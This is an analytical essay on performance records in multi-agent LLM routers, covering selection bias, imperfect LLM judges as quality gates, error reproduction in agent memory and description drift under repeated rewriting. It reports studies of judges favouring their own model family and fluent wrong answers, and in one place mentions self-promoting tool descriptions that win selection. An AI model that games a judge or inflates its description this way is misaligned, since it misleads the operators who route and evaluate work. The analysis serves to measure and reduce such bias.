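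FlyRoute's written descriptions have the same slant. The rewriting prompt tells the model to rely only on queries that succeeded and not to invent capabilities. This guards against exaggeration, but the model gets no information about the agent's failures or the kinds of question the agent never received. The published description of the Server Hardware agent lists many problems the agent has solved, from building storage software to setting up a Jenkins cluster, and mentions no weaknesses. A router cannot tell from this description whether the agent is unable to do an unlisted task or has just never received it.

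FlyRoute's exploration rule can fail to fill such gaps because it multiplies an agent's uncertainty by the similarity between the new question and the agent's stored ones. An agent with no similar success scores zero, however little the system knows about it. The novelty weighting does not reverse this at the published setting, where an agent's score always rises with similarity. When too few agents pass the threshold, the system chooses those with the highest scores. With four agents and two exploration places, even a low-scoring agent will often be chosen, but among fifty it rarely would be.

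When an agent has no recorded successes on a type of task, it is sometimes right to infer that the agent can't do it. For example, a router has good reason never to send database questions to an agent for phone software. But it is a mistake to infer inability when the agent has no recorded successes because another agent was chosen first.

Çapan, Bozal and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fair Personalization by Avoiding Feedback Loops*, simulated this mistake in a recommender that showed a user two of five items at a time. One model treated every choice as a choice among all five, and it overestimated an item that the system always showed. In another run, the user's first 100 choices were between the two worst items, and the model then overestimated those. A second model took account of which items the user had seen. It did not mark down items that had yet to appear, and it eventually learned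 to show the best two. The simulations used a single artificial user, but they show that a record of what was offered can help distinguish items the user rejected from items the user never saw.

### Recording attempts and failures

The simplest remedy is to store every attempt, including failures, and to show the uncertainty beside each success rate. The table compares a record of successes with a record of all attempts for five agents. The 95% confidence intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples, and assume that each agent's tasks were a fair sample.

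| Agent | Success store | Full record | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 630 successes | 630 of 900 | 70% | 67–73% |
| B | 90 successes | 90 of 100 | 90% | 83–94% |
| C | 5 successes | 5 of 50 | 10% | 4–21% |
| D | 5 successes | 5 of 5 | 100% | 57–100% |
| E | Empty | No attempts | Unknown | Unknown |

In the full record, B ranks ahead of A, and C and D differ even though their success stores are the same size. The full record also keeps E from looking like an agent that has failed. The records should be split by kind of task, since an agent can be like B on database questions and like E on code review.

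*The Trinity* (2026) describes a router that works much like this. It chooses among versions of the software that surrounds a model, such as its memory and planning modules. After each task, it records the version it used, the outcome and the cost. Technical failures stay in the record with a score of zero. When a new task arrives, the router retrieves up to ten similar records and a summary of performance and cost. The summary covers only versions that have run, and the others' outcomes remain "unknown".

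Better records do not show how B would have performed on the 900 questions it never received, and if nobody sends it such questions, it can be passed over permanently. More data of the same kind will not correct for the router's selection either. In the example with simple and hard questions, a longer log would only narrow the intervals around A's misleading 86% and B's misleading 82%. Splitting the records by difficulty would fix that case, but only because difficulty was known and recorded.

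The bias in averages of adaptively collected data also remains. Nie and colleagues took two samples each time, using one to guide later choices and the other for estimation. This removes the bias but leaves only half the data for the estimate. In a short run with two options, the estimate's mean squared error was 8% higher than that of the uncorrected averages.

It also helps to record, at the time of each decision, the probability that the router would send the task to each agent, called the propensity, so that analysts can reweight the log later. Khosravi and Huo found that estimates using the true probabilities matched their method without any paid re-testing, but none of the datasets they studied had recorded them.

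A count of all attempts is also only as reliable as the test that sorts them into successes and failures. The video log recorded clicks as the score, but the outcome that mattered was likes. When Khosravi and Huo removed the selection bias completely, the loss was 2.01 likes per 1,000 requests, no better than the 1.76 from using the uncorrected log. The selection bias, which came from the old system's preferences, had partly offset the bias in the click scores, so removing it left the click bias with its full effect.

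## How errors in the quality gate enter the profiles

A full record of attempts does not correct the quality gate's mistakes. The gate can reject a good answer or accept a bad one, and a bad answer in a success store counts as evidence of skill. If the gate makes these mistakes equally often for every agent, acceptance rates still rank the agents correctly, given enough tasks. If it is more lenient with one agent than with another, it can rank the worse agent higher, and more tasks then make the wrong ranking look more certain.

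### The gate as an imperfect test

A quality gate resembles a medical test that misses some patients and wrongly flags some healthy people. As before, p is an agent's true success rate, and the gate accepts good answers with probability g and bad ones with probability b. Then

acceptance rate = p × g + (1 − p) × b

wrong share of the store = (1 − p) × b / [p × g + (1 − p) × b]

If a gate accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, it stores the following out of 100 answers from each agent.

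| True success rate | Good answers stored | Bad answers stored | Wrong share of the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81 | 2 | 2% |
| 60% | 54 | 8 | 13% |
| 30% | 27 | 14 | 34% |

Without the gate, 40% of the second agent's entries and 70% of the third's would be wrong. Even with it, a weak agent's store contains far more errors than a strong one's. Similarly, an agent's entries about hard tasks contain more errors than its entries about easy ones, so its profile is least reliable about the work it does worst.

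The acceptance rate also equals b + (g − b) × p. If g is larger than b and both are the same for all agents, a better agent has a higher acceptance rate, but the gate shrinks the differences between agents. Here g − b is 0.7, so a 30-point gap in true success becomes a 21-point gap in acceptance, and the system needs roughly twice as many tasks to detect it.

### When the gate is more lenient with one agent

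Suppose one agent writes long, confident answers and another writes short, plain ones. The gate accepts good answers from both at the same rate, but it also often accepts the first agent's bad answers.

| | Fluent agent | Terse agent |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 60% |
| Good answers accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Bad answers accepted | 40% | 10% |
| Acceptance rate | 65% | 58% |
| Wrong share of the store | 31% | 7% |

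The terse agent is better, but the fluent agent has the higher acceptance rate. This happens whenever the gate accepts more than 26% of the fluent agent's bad answers.

More trials make this worse. The fluent agent leads about three times in four after 50 tasks each, and more than 99.9% of the time after 1,000 tasks each. Exploration and larger samples reduce random error but leave the gate's bias unchanged.

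It is possible to undo the bias if someone measures g and b separately for each agent:

p = (acceptance rate − b) / (g − b)

For the fluent agent this gives (0.65 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.5, and for the terse agent (0.58 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.6. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect diagnostic tests.

Real judges make different errors for different models. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, gave the same questions to four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model. They compared a model judge's marks with the answer key on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU (general knowledge) and MedQA (medicine).

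| Benchmark | Model | Correct by answer key | Full marks from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Smallest | 53.2% | 42.4% |
| MMLU | Largest | 82.1% | 58.3% |
| MedQA | Smallest | 42.9% | 38.1% |
| MedQA | Largest | 83.3% | 88.8% |

On MMLU, the judge underrated both models, and the larger one by more, so a 29-point gap between them looked like 16 points. On MedQA, it underrated the small model and overrated the large one, often giving full marks to the large model's polished medical prose when it chose the wrong letter. Some of the disagreement on MMLU comes from a length limit that cut off 65% of the replies.

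The judge ranked the four Gemma models in the right order, but its comparisons across model families look less reliable. It gave Llama-3.1-8B full marks on 65.5% of MMLU questions, a higher share than it gave the much larger Gemma. Garg and Sagtani don't report an answer-key score for the Llama model. That score would have to exceed the larger Gemma's 82.1% for the judge's order to be right, which is unlikely for a model of Llama's size.

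### The judge in FlyRoute

FlyRoute's judge scores an agent's answer without a reference answer. Its prompt caps refusals and empty replies at 0.35 out of 1, gives middling scores to answers that miss the main point, and reserves high scores for concrete, actionable answers that are mostly free of contradictions. The prompt warns against invented facts, but the judge is a small model with no tools and can do little to detect them. An answer that names a plausible but non-existent software setting could easily score above 0.7.

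The prompt can also identify the agent that produced the answer. It then includes an instruction to consider whether the answer "reads like domain-plausible developer guidance for that route". A wrong answer can meet this criterion, which concerns only style and subject. The criterion could even help confirm a routing mistake. Suppose the router sends a question about server hardware to the cloud agent, which replies with fluent advice about cloud services. The judge may accept the reply because it is typical of the cloud agent. The question then enters the cloud agent's store, where the router will find it when a similar question arrives. Since the same model routes questions and judges answers, the judge may well misread the question as the router did.

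Accepting every answer lowered FlyRoute's routing accuracy by only 1.4 points, but this is little evidence of how good the judge is. The router never receives the stored answers, and routing accuracy measures only whether it picks the right agent, so a bad answer from that agent doesn't lower the score. Bad answers would matter more if several agents overlapped and the router had to identify which of them answers best. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on the judge's calibration, prompt and model.

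### Do judges favour their own models?

If a system's agents run on different models, a judge that favours models from its own family will be more lenient with some agents than with others. Most recent studies find such a preference, although its size is in dispute.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four companies answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven. Because both ranks are for the same answer, any difference between them is not due to a model writing better answers.

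All eight models ranked their own answers too high, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Judges favoured their company's two models by a similar amount, 1.27 places, though that average includes their own answers. Removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference, and naming the model that wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a subset of the questions. The judges were therefore probably responding to something in the answers, such as style, formatting or shared ideas about medicine. The comparison is only between models, because the doctors' review of the answers was still incomplete.

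*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) also found the bias when judges checked answers against specific criteria. It was stronger for answers the judge identified as its own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined judges of image captions and found signs of favouritism in nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models. FlyRoute's judge is also a Qwen model.

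There is good reason to suspect that some of these estimates are too high. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model which always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker model may be right. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) cite Roytburg and colleagues' estimate that judges' difficulty in assessing hard questions accounts for about 90% of measured self-preference.

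Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. The same models then scored the sets from 1 to 7. Once the researchers adjusted for set quality and judge severity, and excluded two judges that gave nearly every set the same score, the judges no longer favored their own sets in blind scoring. But when the sets were labeled, judges scored a set 0.43 points higher if the prompt called it "your own selection" than if it credited another language model, regardless of which model had chosen it.

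The two main experiments are compatible if the bias depends mostly on prose style. Doctors' questions call for written answers with a recognisable style, while a list of story ingredients has no such style. Agents also write prose, so the result from medicine is the better guide to a quality gate. But neither study measures g or b, and a bias of 1.22 places in a ranking cannot be converted into a number of bad answers accepted.

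### What happens when bad answers enter an agent's memory

The most direct evidence on the harm from a poor gate comes from agents that consult their own past work. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three such agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, all running mainly on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. Before each task, an agent retrieves one to four similar past tasks to use as examples.

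The researchers started each agent with a small memory and compared four rules for adding to it:

- **Fixed:** add nothing to the initial examples, which come with correct answers.
- **Add all:** store every task and answer.
- **Coarse:** store an answer if a language model approves it.
- **Strict:** store an answer if it passes a check against the correct one. This stands in for a careful human reviewer.

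The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed successfully, with the final number of memory entries in brackets.

| Rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16.89 (100) | 40.53 (180) | 60.25 (100) |
| Add all | 13.04 (2,411) | 32.48 (2,125) | 60.00 (1,300) |
| Coarse | 31.35 (1,881) | 37.03 (1,161) | 60.67 (1,083) |
| Strict | 38.86 (1,012) | 50.94 (1,178) | 63.33 (860) |

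Strict checking worked best for all three agents. EHRAgent and AgentDriver did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing, while CIC-IoT Agent hardly changed. The coarse judge nearly doubled EHRAgent's success rate, but AgentDriver did worse with it than with its fixed memory.

The coarse judges were lenient, as the memory sizes show. EHRAgent's memory gained 1,781 entries, but the agent got only about 750 of its 2,392 tasks right, so at least 58% of the new entries were wrong. The same calculation gives at least 24% for AgentDriver and at least 26% for CIC-IoT Agent.

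EHRAgent gained the most, despite having the highest share of flawed examples in its memory. It started from a very low success rate with only 100 examples, so even a mixed collection probably gave it more useful matches. AgentDriver already did fairly well with correct examples, which its own flawed plans then crowded out. Its judge also tested for the wrong thing. Following its prompt, the judge checked whether the car moved roughly towards its goal, stayed on drivable ground and avoided collisions, whereas success required a path close to the one in the driving data.

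Xiong and colleagues traced the damage to what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent tends to produce a similar answer, including any mistake. If the new answer is also stored, later tasks can copy the mistake from either one. To measure this for AgentDriver, they reran each rule with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's own paths with correct ones. The gap between the two versions widened over time under the add-all and coarse rules but closed under the strict rule.

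In terms of the gate formula, a larger share of bad entries in memory lowers p, which raises that share further. This applies directly to AgentNet, whose agents imitate steps from their own memories. FlyRoute's stores guide the router instead, so a bad entry can misdirect a task but does not make the agent itself worse.

Deleting entries later can repair some of the damage, but only with a good checker. One of the researchers' rules removes an entry after repeated use if the tasks that relied on it went badly on average. Another removes entries that the agent has rarely retrieved in recent tasks, and a third removes only entries that meet both conditions.

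| Checker | Deletion rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | None | 31.35 | 37.04 | 60.67 |
| Coarse | Rarely used | 30.30 | 36.39 | 59.58 |
| Coarse | Poor results | 32.04 | 34.02 | 53.08 |
| Coarse | Both | 29.52 | 35.63 | 53.83 |
| Strict | None | 38.89 | 50.94 | 63.33 |
| Strict | Rarely used | 39.04 | 50.94 | 61.83 |
| Strict | Poor results | 42.65 | 51.81 | 67.67 |
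| Strict | Both | 42.88 | 49.81 | 63.50 |

Removing entries with poor results helped every agent when the strict checker was used. With the coarse checker, it lowered CIC-IoT Agent's performance by more than seven points, because the same errors that had let bad examples into memory also led to good ones being removed. Removing rarely used entries does not require judging their quality. It reduced memory sizes by 60% to 85% and never lowered performance by more than two points.

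### Repeated learning from filtered outputs

Mathematical work on generative models explains where such a loop leads if it runs for long enough. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study a model that produces several outputs at a time, of which a person or program picks one. The next version of the model learns to reproduce the picks, and the process repeats. Each output x has a score r(x), and a higher score makes it more likely to be picked. When there are many outputs to choose from, the probability of producing x changes in each round to

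new P(x) = old P(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over all outputs)

If one style of answer scores 0.5 higher than another, the odds of getting the higher-scoring style rather than the other grow by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, each round. After ten rounds, even odds become 148 to 1. The average of e^r, where r is the score, provably rises to the highest level the first model could reach, and its variance falls to zero. The proof assumes that the score has an upper limit, that each new model reproduces the selected answers exactly, and that it learns from nothing else.

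The filter can change a trait without targeting it. In one experiment, researchers kept images on which a classifier was confident, whatever they showed. The classifier was more confident about some subjects than others, so the mix of subjects became steadily more uneven. Adding real photographs to each round kept the subjects roughly balanced, and the confidence score still rose.

That theory takes the filter's score as the goal. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, ask what happens when the filter is wrong about the truth. They analyse linear regression, in which a model estimates a set of numbers θ. A verifier accepts or rejects the model's synthetic data according to its own estimate, θ_c. After k rounds,

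expected squared distance to θ_c ≤ ρ^(2k) × initial squared distance to θ_c + sampling noise

where ρ is between 0 and 1. If each round uses more data than the last, without limit, the noise vanishes and the model ends at θ_c, wherever the truth lies. With an unbiased verifier, it reaches the truth. With a slightly biased one, it improves at first, because filtering removes random error, and then levels off or gets worse. A badly biased verifier makes it worse than it was at the start. A stricter verifier gets the model to θ_c sooner but does not change the destination, so raising a gate's threshold may not remove its bias.

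Their experiments with more complex models fit this pattern. An image generator that began with 500 pictures of handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds under a strong verifier and then levelled off. With weaker verifiers, it levelled off early or deteriorated.

Most routers do not retrain their agents, but a similar calculation applies to routing shares. Suppose that each round, the router divides tasks in proportion to the answers that the gate accepted in the previous round:

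new s_i = old s_i × (acceptance rate of i) / (average acceptance rate)

This is the same equation as before, with the acceptance rate in place of e^r. If the fluent and terse agents start with equal shares, the fluent agent's odds grow by a factor of 0.65/0.58, or 1.12, per round. After 20 rounds it receives 91% of the tasks, although it is the worse agent and neither agent has changed. If the router counts all past successes instead of the latest round's, the shift is slower but in the same direction.

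Agents' answers can also change without any training. In *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), three language models repeatedly read a random half of a shared collection of posts, answered a question about Bitcoin, and added their answers to the collection. A measure of the distance between their answers fell from about 20 to about 5 over 60 rounds. The experiment had no quality filter, so it shows that shared text can make models' answers more alike, but not that a gate determines what they converge on.

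The prediction of permanent collapse does not carry over, because it concerns retrained models, which can lose the ability to produce what the filter rejected. An agent that is not retrained keeps its abilities, and an operator can clear its store. The mathematics also treats the filter as fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends it to preferences that change along with the model, and the model can then drift as well as lose variety. Something similar could happen in FlyRoute, whose judge prompt has an optional slot for example answers. If those examples came from the success store, past errors would help set the standard for new answers.

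### Reducing the gate's errors

The best gate, where possible, tests an answer by running it or comparing it with a known result. The strict rule's lead over the coarse one in the memory experiments suggests how much this can help. But in the Gemma tests, a program failed to find an answer letter in 12.4% of the smallest model's MMLU replies and 5.4% of the largest model's, so a gate that counted those replies as failures would penalise the smaller model more. Such checks also cover only part of most agents' work. An agent that writes code and gives design advice would build up a reliable record only for the code.

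For everything else, people can check a random sample of each agent's answers to estimate g and b. The sample has to include rejected answers, which FlyRoute discards. With 100 bad answers from each agent, reviewers could estimate b to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to detect a difference as large as that between 40% and 10%. The correction formula would then give a fairer ranking. Adding some human-approved examples to the store is a weaker remedy. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data failed to correct an image generator that learned from maliciously selected outputs, though malicious selection is a harsher test than an ordinary biased judge.

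Hiding the agent's identity from the judge takes almost no effort and would remove FlyRoute's question about whether an answer suits its route. The experiment with story ingredients shows that labels alone can shift scores. But the judges of medical answers were just as biased without names, so hiding names will not be enough where the judge can recognize an agent by its style.

Using several judges from unrelated model families can reduce the effect of any one judge's bias. Suppose three judges vote and make their errors independently. If one accepts 40% of the fluent agent's bad answers and the other two accept 10%, the majority accepts about 8%. If all three accept 10% of the terse agent's bad answers, the majority accepts about 3%. The gap between the agents is about five points, compared with 30 under the biased judge alone, but each answer needs three judgments instead of one.

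However, judges that share a bias will not cancel it out. Ansari and colleagues found that answers ranked 1.31 places better for each doubling in length, averaged over judges from all four companies. A panel of those judges would still tend to favour a long-winded agent, and the judges' agreement would make the result look more trustworthy than it is. Only a check from outside the panel, such as a human sample or a test with a known answer, would reveal the error.

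## How repeated rewriting changes an agent's description

Even with a perfect quality gate, a description can drift from what the agent can do. Each time a language model rewrites the text, it has to fit old claims and new evidence into a limited space. Anything it leaves out is missing from the text that the next rewrite starts from.

### How a skill disappears

FlyRoute's rewriting model receives the older descriptions and at most 30 recent successes. Because 20 of those 30 are new each time, a query appears in only one or two rewrites. After that, the skill it demonstrated stays in the description only if the model copies it from the older descriptions.

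Li and colleagues tell the model to keep earlier wording that still holds, but to follow the newest evidence where the two conflict. They do not say what to cut once the text reaches its limit of 500 Chinese characters, roughly 300 English words.

Suppose agent B is the only database agent that can repair damaged backups, and users rarely need this. Its description might change as follows.

| Rewrite | Successes the model sees | New description |
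|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 on slow queries, 9 on access rights, 3 on damaged backups | Speeds up slow queries, sets access rights and repairs damaged backups |
| 2 | 19 on slow queries, 11 on access rights | Speeds up slow queries and sets access rights; some experience with backups |
| 3 | 22 on slow queries, 8 on index design | Speeds up queries and designs indexes; also handles access rights and maintenance |
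| 4 | 30 on slow queries and indexes | Expert in query speed, including indexes, caching and execution plans |

Each version fairly summarizes the latest evidence, but the fourth no longer mentions backups. When a user next reports a damaged backup, the router picks agent A, whose description includes "general database maintenance". B gets no more backup questions, so it records no new successes that would return backups to its description.

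The risk depends on how rare the skill is. If backups account for 1% of B's successes, a set of 30 contains none about 74% of the time (0.99^30). If the model drops the mention of backups in one out of five such cases, the mention has about an 80% chance of disappearing within ten rewrites. If backups account for 10% of B's successes, the chance is about 8%.

FlyRoute has two safeguards against this that a router using only the latest descriptions would lack. Its router also searches the success stores, where B's three backup repairs remain, and its prompt always includes the developers' original one-line descriptions. These safeguards may help explain why removing rewriting changed FlyRoute's accuracy by only half a point.

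The learned descriptions that Li and colleagues published include very narrow details. The one for the AI Accelerator agent names a single function for reporting faults, a detail that probably came from one or two recent questions. They published only one version per agent, so we cannot tell what earlier versions contained.

### The theory of iterated learning

Researchers who study language evolution have analysed a similar process called iterated learning, in which each person learns a language from the previous learner and then teaches it to the next. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) derives the long-run outcome of such a chain when every learner follows Bayes' rule.

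All the learners start with the same prior, which is the probability they give to each possible language before hearing any of it. A learner hears some sentences d, updates these probabilities, picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces sentences for the next learner. If the teacher's language is j, the learner ends up with language i with probability

P(i | j) = sum over all d of P(i | d) × P(d | j)

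Now suppose the teacher's language is itself distributed according to the prior. Averaged over all teachers, the sentences then have their overall probability P(d), and the learner ends up with language i with probability

sum over all d of P(i | d) × P(d) = P(i)

If one generation's languages are distributed according to the learners' prior, the next generation's will be too, so the chain stays at the prior once it reaches it. As long as learners can move from any language to any other, the chain will reach the prior from any starting point, and the first speaker's language eventually has no influence.

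In B's case, the languages correspond to two beliefs, that B can repair backups or that it can't. Suppose the rewriting model's prior is that one database agent in ten can. A text mentions backups 90% of the time if the model that wrote it believed B had the skill, and 10% of the time if it didn't. If each rewrite relies only on the previous text, the probability that the model believes B has the skill falls from 100% to 45% after one rewrite, 24% after two and 11% after five. It levels off at the prior of 10%, even though B can repair backups throughout.

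FlyRoute differs from this chain because each rewrite also includes new evidence. In the example, if each rewrite had an even chance of using one fair observation of B's work instead of the old text, the probability would settle at 32%. If every rewrite used a new observation, it would reach only 45%, because each rewrite would ignore the earlier observations. A model that read ten observations together would almost certainly recognise the skill.

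New evidence therefore protects common skills much better than rare ones. Almost every set of 30 successes includes some of B's everyday work, so the model's prior hardly affects how that work is described. Most sets include no backup repairs, so the old text is the main source of information about them, much as in the theory. The evidence is also biased, because the router stops sending B backup questions once the description stops mentioning them.

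The theory also assumes that each learner has a single teacher. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, found that when learners have several teachers, the outcome no longer simply reflects the prior. In FlyRoute, the developer's description acts as a second teacher that never changes.

The theory also assumes that learners choose beliefs at random, in proportion to their updated probabilities. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes this from deterministic choice in language models. If the prior in the backup example were slightly below 10%, a deterministic model, which always chooses the likelier belief, would drop the skill at the first rewrite and never restore it.

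Language models are not ideal Bayesian learners, so the theory is better at showing what could go wrong than at predicting how fast. But chains of models show a similar pull. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that when texts were passed from one model to the next, biases too small to matter in one output could build up over many. The effect was stronger for toxicity than for length.

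### Experiments on repeated rewriting

An experiment with an agent that keeps notes on how to solve problems suggests that rewriting the notes can itself do harm. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. The model wrote notes from the correct solutions to those same puzzles. It still solved all 19, even after 50 rounds, when it summarised all the solutions together, but it solved only 10 by the tenth round when it updated its notes after each puzzle.

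The researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, so accuracy might have dropped somewhat on a retest by chance. But accuracy did not drop with notes written from all the solutions together. In a larger test with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy fell from 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles to 38.5% after ten passes.

More capable models did not avoid the problem, even when they could inspect, revise and delete their notes as they liked.

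| Model | Accuracy without notes | Best accuracy with notes | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best score is the highest of several noisy measurements, so part of each later fall is probably chance. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended ten points below the scores they got without any notes, while Claude Sonnet 5 was still eight points above its own no-notes score.

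Zhang, Lin and colleagues found three kinds of error in the notes. Models merged lessons from different kinds of problem, left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, and fitted the notes too closely to the examples they were given. This last error is a particular danger for agent profiles, because if a router sends an agent mostly one kind of work, the rewriting model will get only a narrow set of examples.

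Notes can also shrink suddenly. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that rewrote all its notes after every task in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. After 60 steps, the notes contained 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words) and the agent scored 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no notes. The researchers call this context collapse. It is a single case, but it shows that one bad rewrite can discard most of an agent's notes. FlyRoute limits the length of its descriptions, so they cannot collapse from such a size, but the limit also forces the model to leave out detail in every rewrite.

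These experiments tested notes for solving problems, which differ from descriptions for a router. FlyRoute's own replay is more reassuring. If the Cloud Services agent stored a success for every question in its area, its description went through about 180 rewrites, and overall routing accuracy still rose. However, overall accuracy depends mostly on common questions, so it would barely change if an agent lost a rare skill.

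### Error reproduction

A mistake in a description can return even after someone deletes it. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction. Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen stores the mistaken rule "search every cupboard before using the microwave". It follows the rule and wastes several steps, but still heats the food. The record now shows a successful task that began with a cupboard search. A model that summarises this record may produce the same rule again without seeing the original.

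Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested four kinds of memory with three models: Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it. The text-based benchmarks were ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks.

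| What the agent keeps | Mean success after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Records of past tasks, with temporary summaries discarded after use | 59.9% |
| Records of past tasks | 53.5% |
| Summaries | 49.0% |
| Records and summaries | 49.3% |

The first design, called Anti-Persistence, beat stored records alone in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, and beat records plus summaries in eight. It also needed the fewest model calls on average. Agents with stored summaries still did better than the same agents with no memory, which averaged about 41%.

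For each task, Anti-Persistence chooses whether to use the records directly or summarise them in one of three ways, based on what worked for similar tasks. Its 6.4-point lead over stored records therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of discarding summaries. A separate test measures that benefit more directly by comparing two versions that could both write a summary for the current task. One stored the summary afterwards and the other discarded it.

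| Model and benchmark | Summary discarded | Summary stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding summaries helped in every case, though by widely varying amounts. This shows that storing them did harm, but not that the harm came from errors leading to more of the same errors.

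To check whether harmful summaries lead to more harmful summaries, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou flagged a summary if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that did not. In most of six settings, summaries were more likely to be flagged if they came from tasks in which the agent had used an earlier flagged summary. The largest gap was 55 points. The researchers stress that these are only associations, since hard tasks, for example, could make both the old and the new summary look harmful. They acknowledge that discarding summaries does not fully break the cycle, because a temporary summary affects the agent's actions, and the record of those actions stays in memory.

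Checking summaries before storing them had mixed results. On WebShop, the agent that kept only summaries succeeded 46.0% of the time when GPT-5.5 screened each new summary, up from 38.7% without screening. But permanently adding the selected summaries to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. The researchers give no margins of error for this test.

The same cycle could occur in a router. If agent A's description wrongly lists backups as a strength, the router sends A more backup questions. A lenient gate records some of A's bad answers as successes, and the next description lists backups again because of them. Deleting backups from the description would not remove those records, so the next rewrite could bring the error back. Xiong and colleagues' agents had a related problem, copying mistakes from their stored examples.

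### Small changes in wording

Rewriting an agent's description can change which agent gets the work, even if every statement in the new version is true. Faghih and colleagues found that self-promotion had large effects, but plainer edits also mattered when two tools had the same function. Across ten models, a tool whose description included a usage example was used correctly in 53.2% of cases, compared with 31.5% for the tool with the original description. With a longer description, the rate was 48.1%, compared with 39.0% for the original.

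Rewriting often makes both of these changes, and in FlyRoute it could favour agents that are already busy. Until a new agent has enough successes for its first rewrite, its short original description competes with longer ones full of specific examples. The experiments compared identical tools, so the effect is probably smaller when agents do clearly different things.

The order in which tools or agents are listed can matter more than the wording of their descriptions. When Faghih and colleagues offered GPT-4.1 two identical tools with identical descriptions, it correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the second. FlyRoute's published prompt lists Cloud Services first, which might be one reason its router favoured that agent when it was given only descriptions, but Li and colleagues did not test other orders.

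### Ways to limit drift

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested several ways of updating notes, using GPT-5.4 and the same sequence of puzzles.

| How the model updates its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Can rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Can only add entries | 50.0% |
| Can add and delete entries, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Can only add entries, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the original records and writes no notes | 76.6% |

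The influence of old notes on new ones appears to have done more harm than rewriting, although the researchers call rewriting the most damaging single step. Preventing rewriting raised accuracy by about seven points, and hiding the old notes as well raised it by another 20.

The natural remedy is to rebuild each description from the original records without showing the model the previous version. FlyRoute could do this, since its success stores keep every accepted answer. But the model would need examples from the agent's whole history. A description built from only the latest 30 successes would lose rare skills even sooner than one that also drew on the old text. A better sample would include a few successes from each kind of task, however old. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also got better notes when the model summarised each kind of task separately. Rebuilding doesn't correct errors in the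 records, so bad answers that passed the gate would still need to be removed.

A second remedy is to edit a description item by item. Zhang, Hu and colleagues store each lesson as a separate entry, with counts of how often it helped or harmed. A language model proposes new entries, and ordinary code merges them into the list. On AppWorld's standard test, this scored 76.2%, compared with 67.3% when the model rewrote all its notes each time. In a router, each skill could have its own line with the number of attempts, the number of successes and the date of the latest success. B's line on backups would then show three old successes instead of disappearing.

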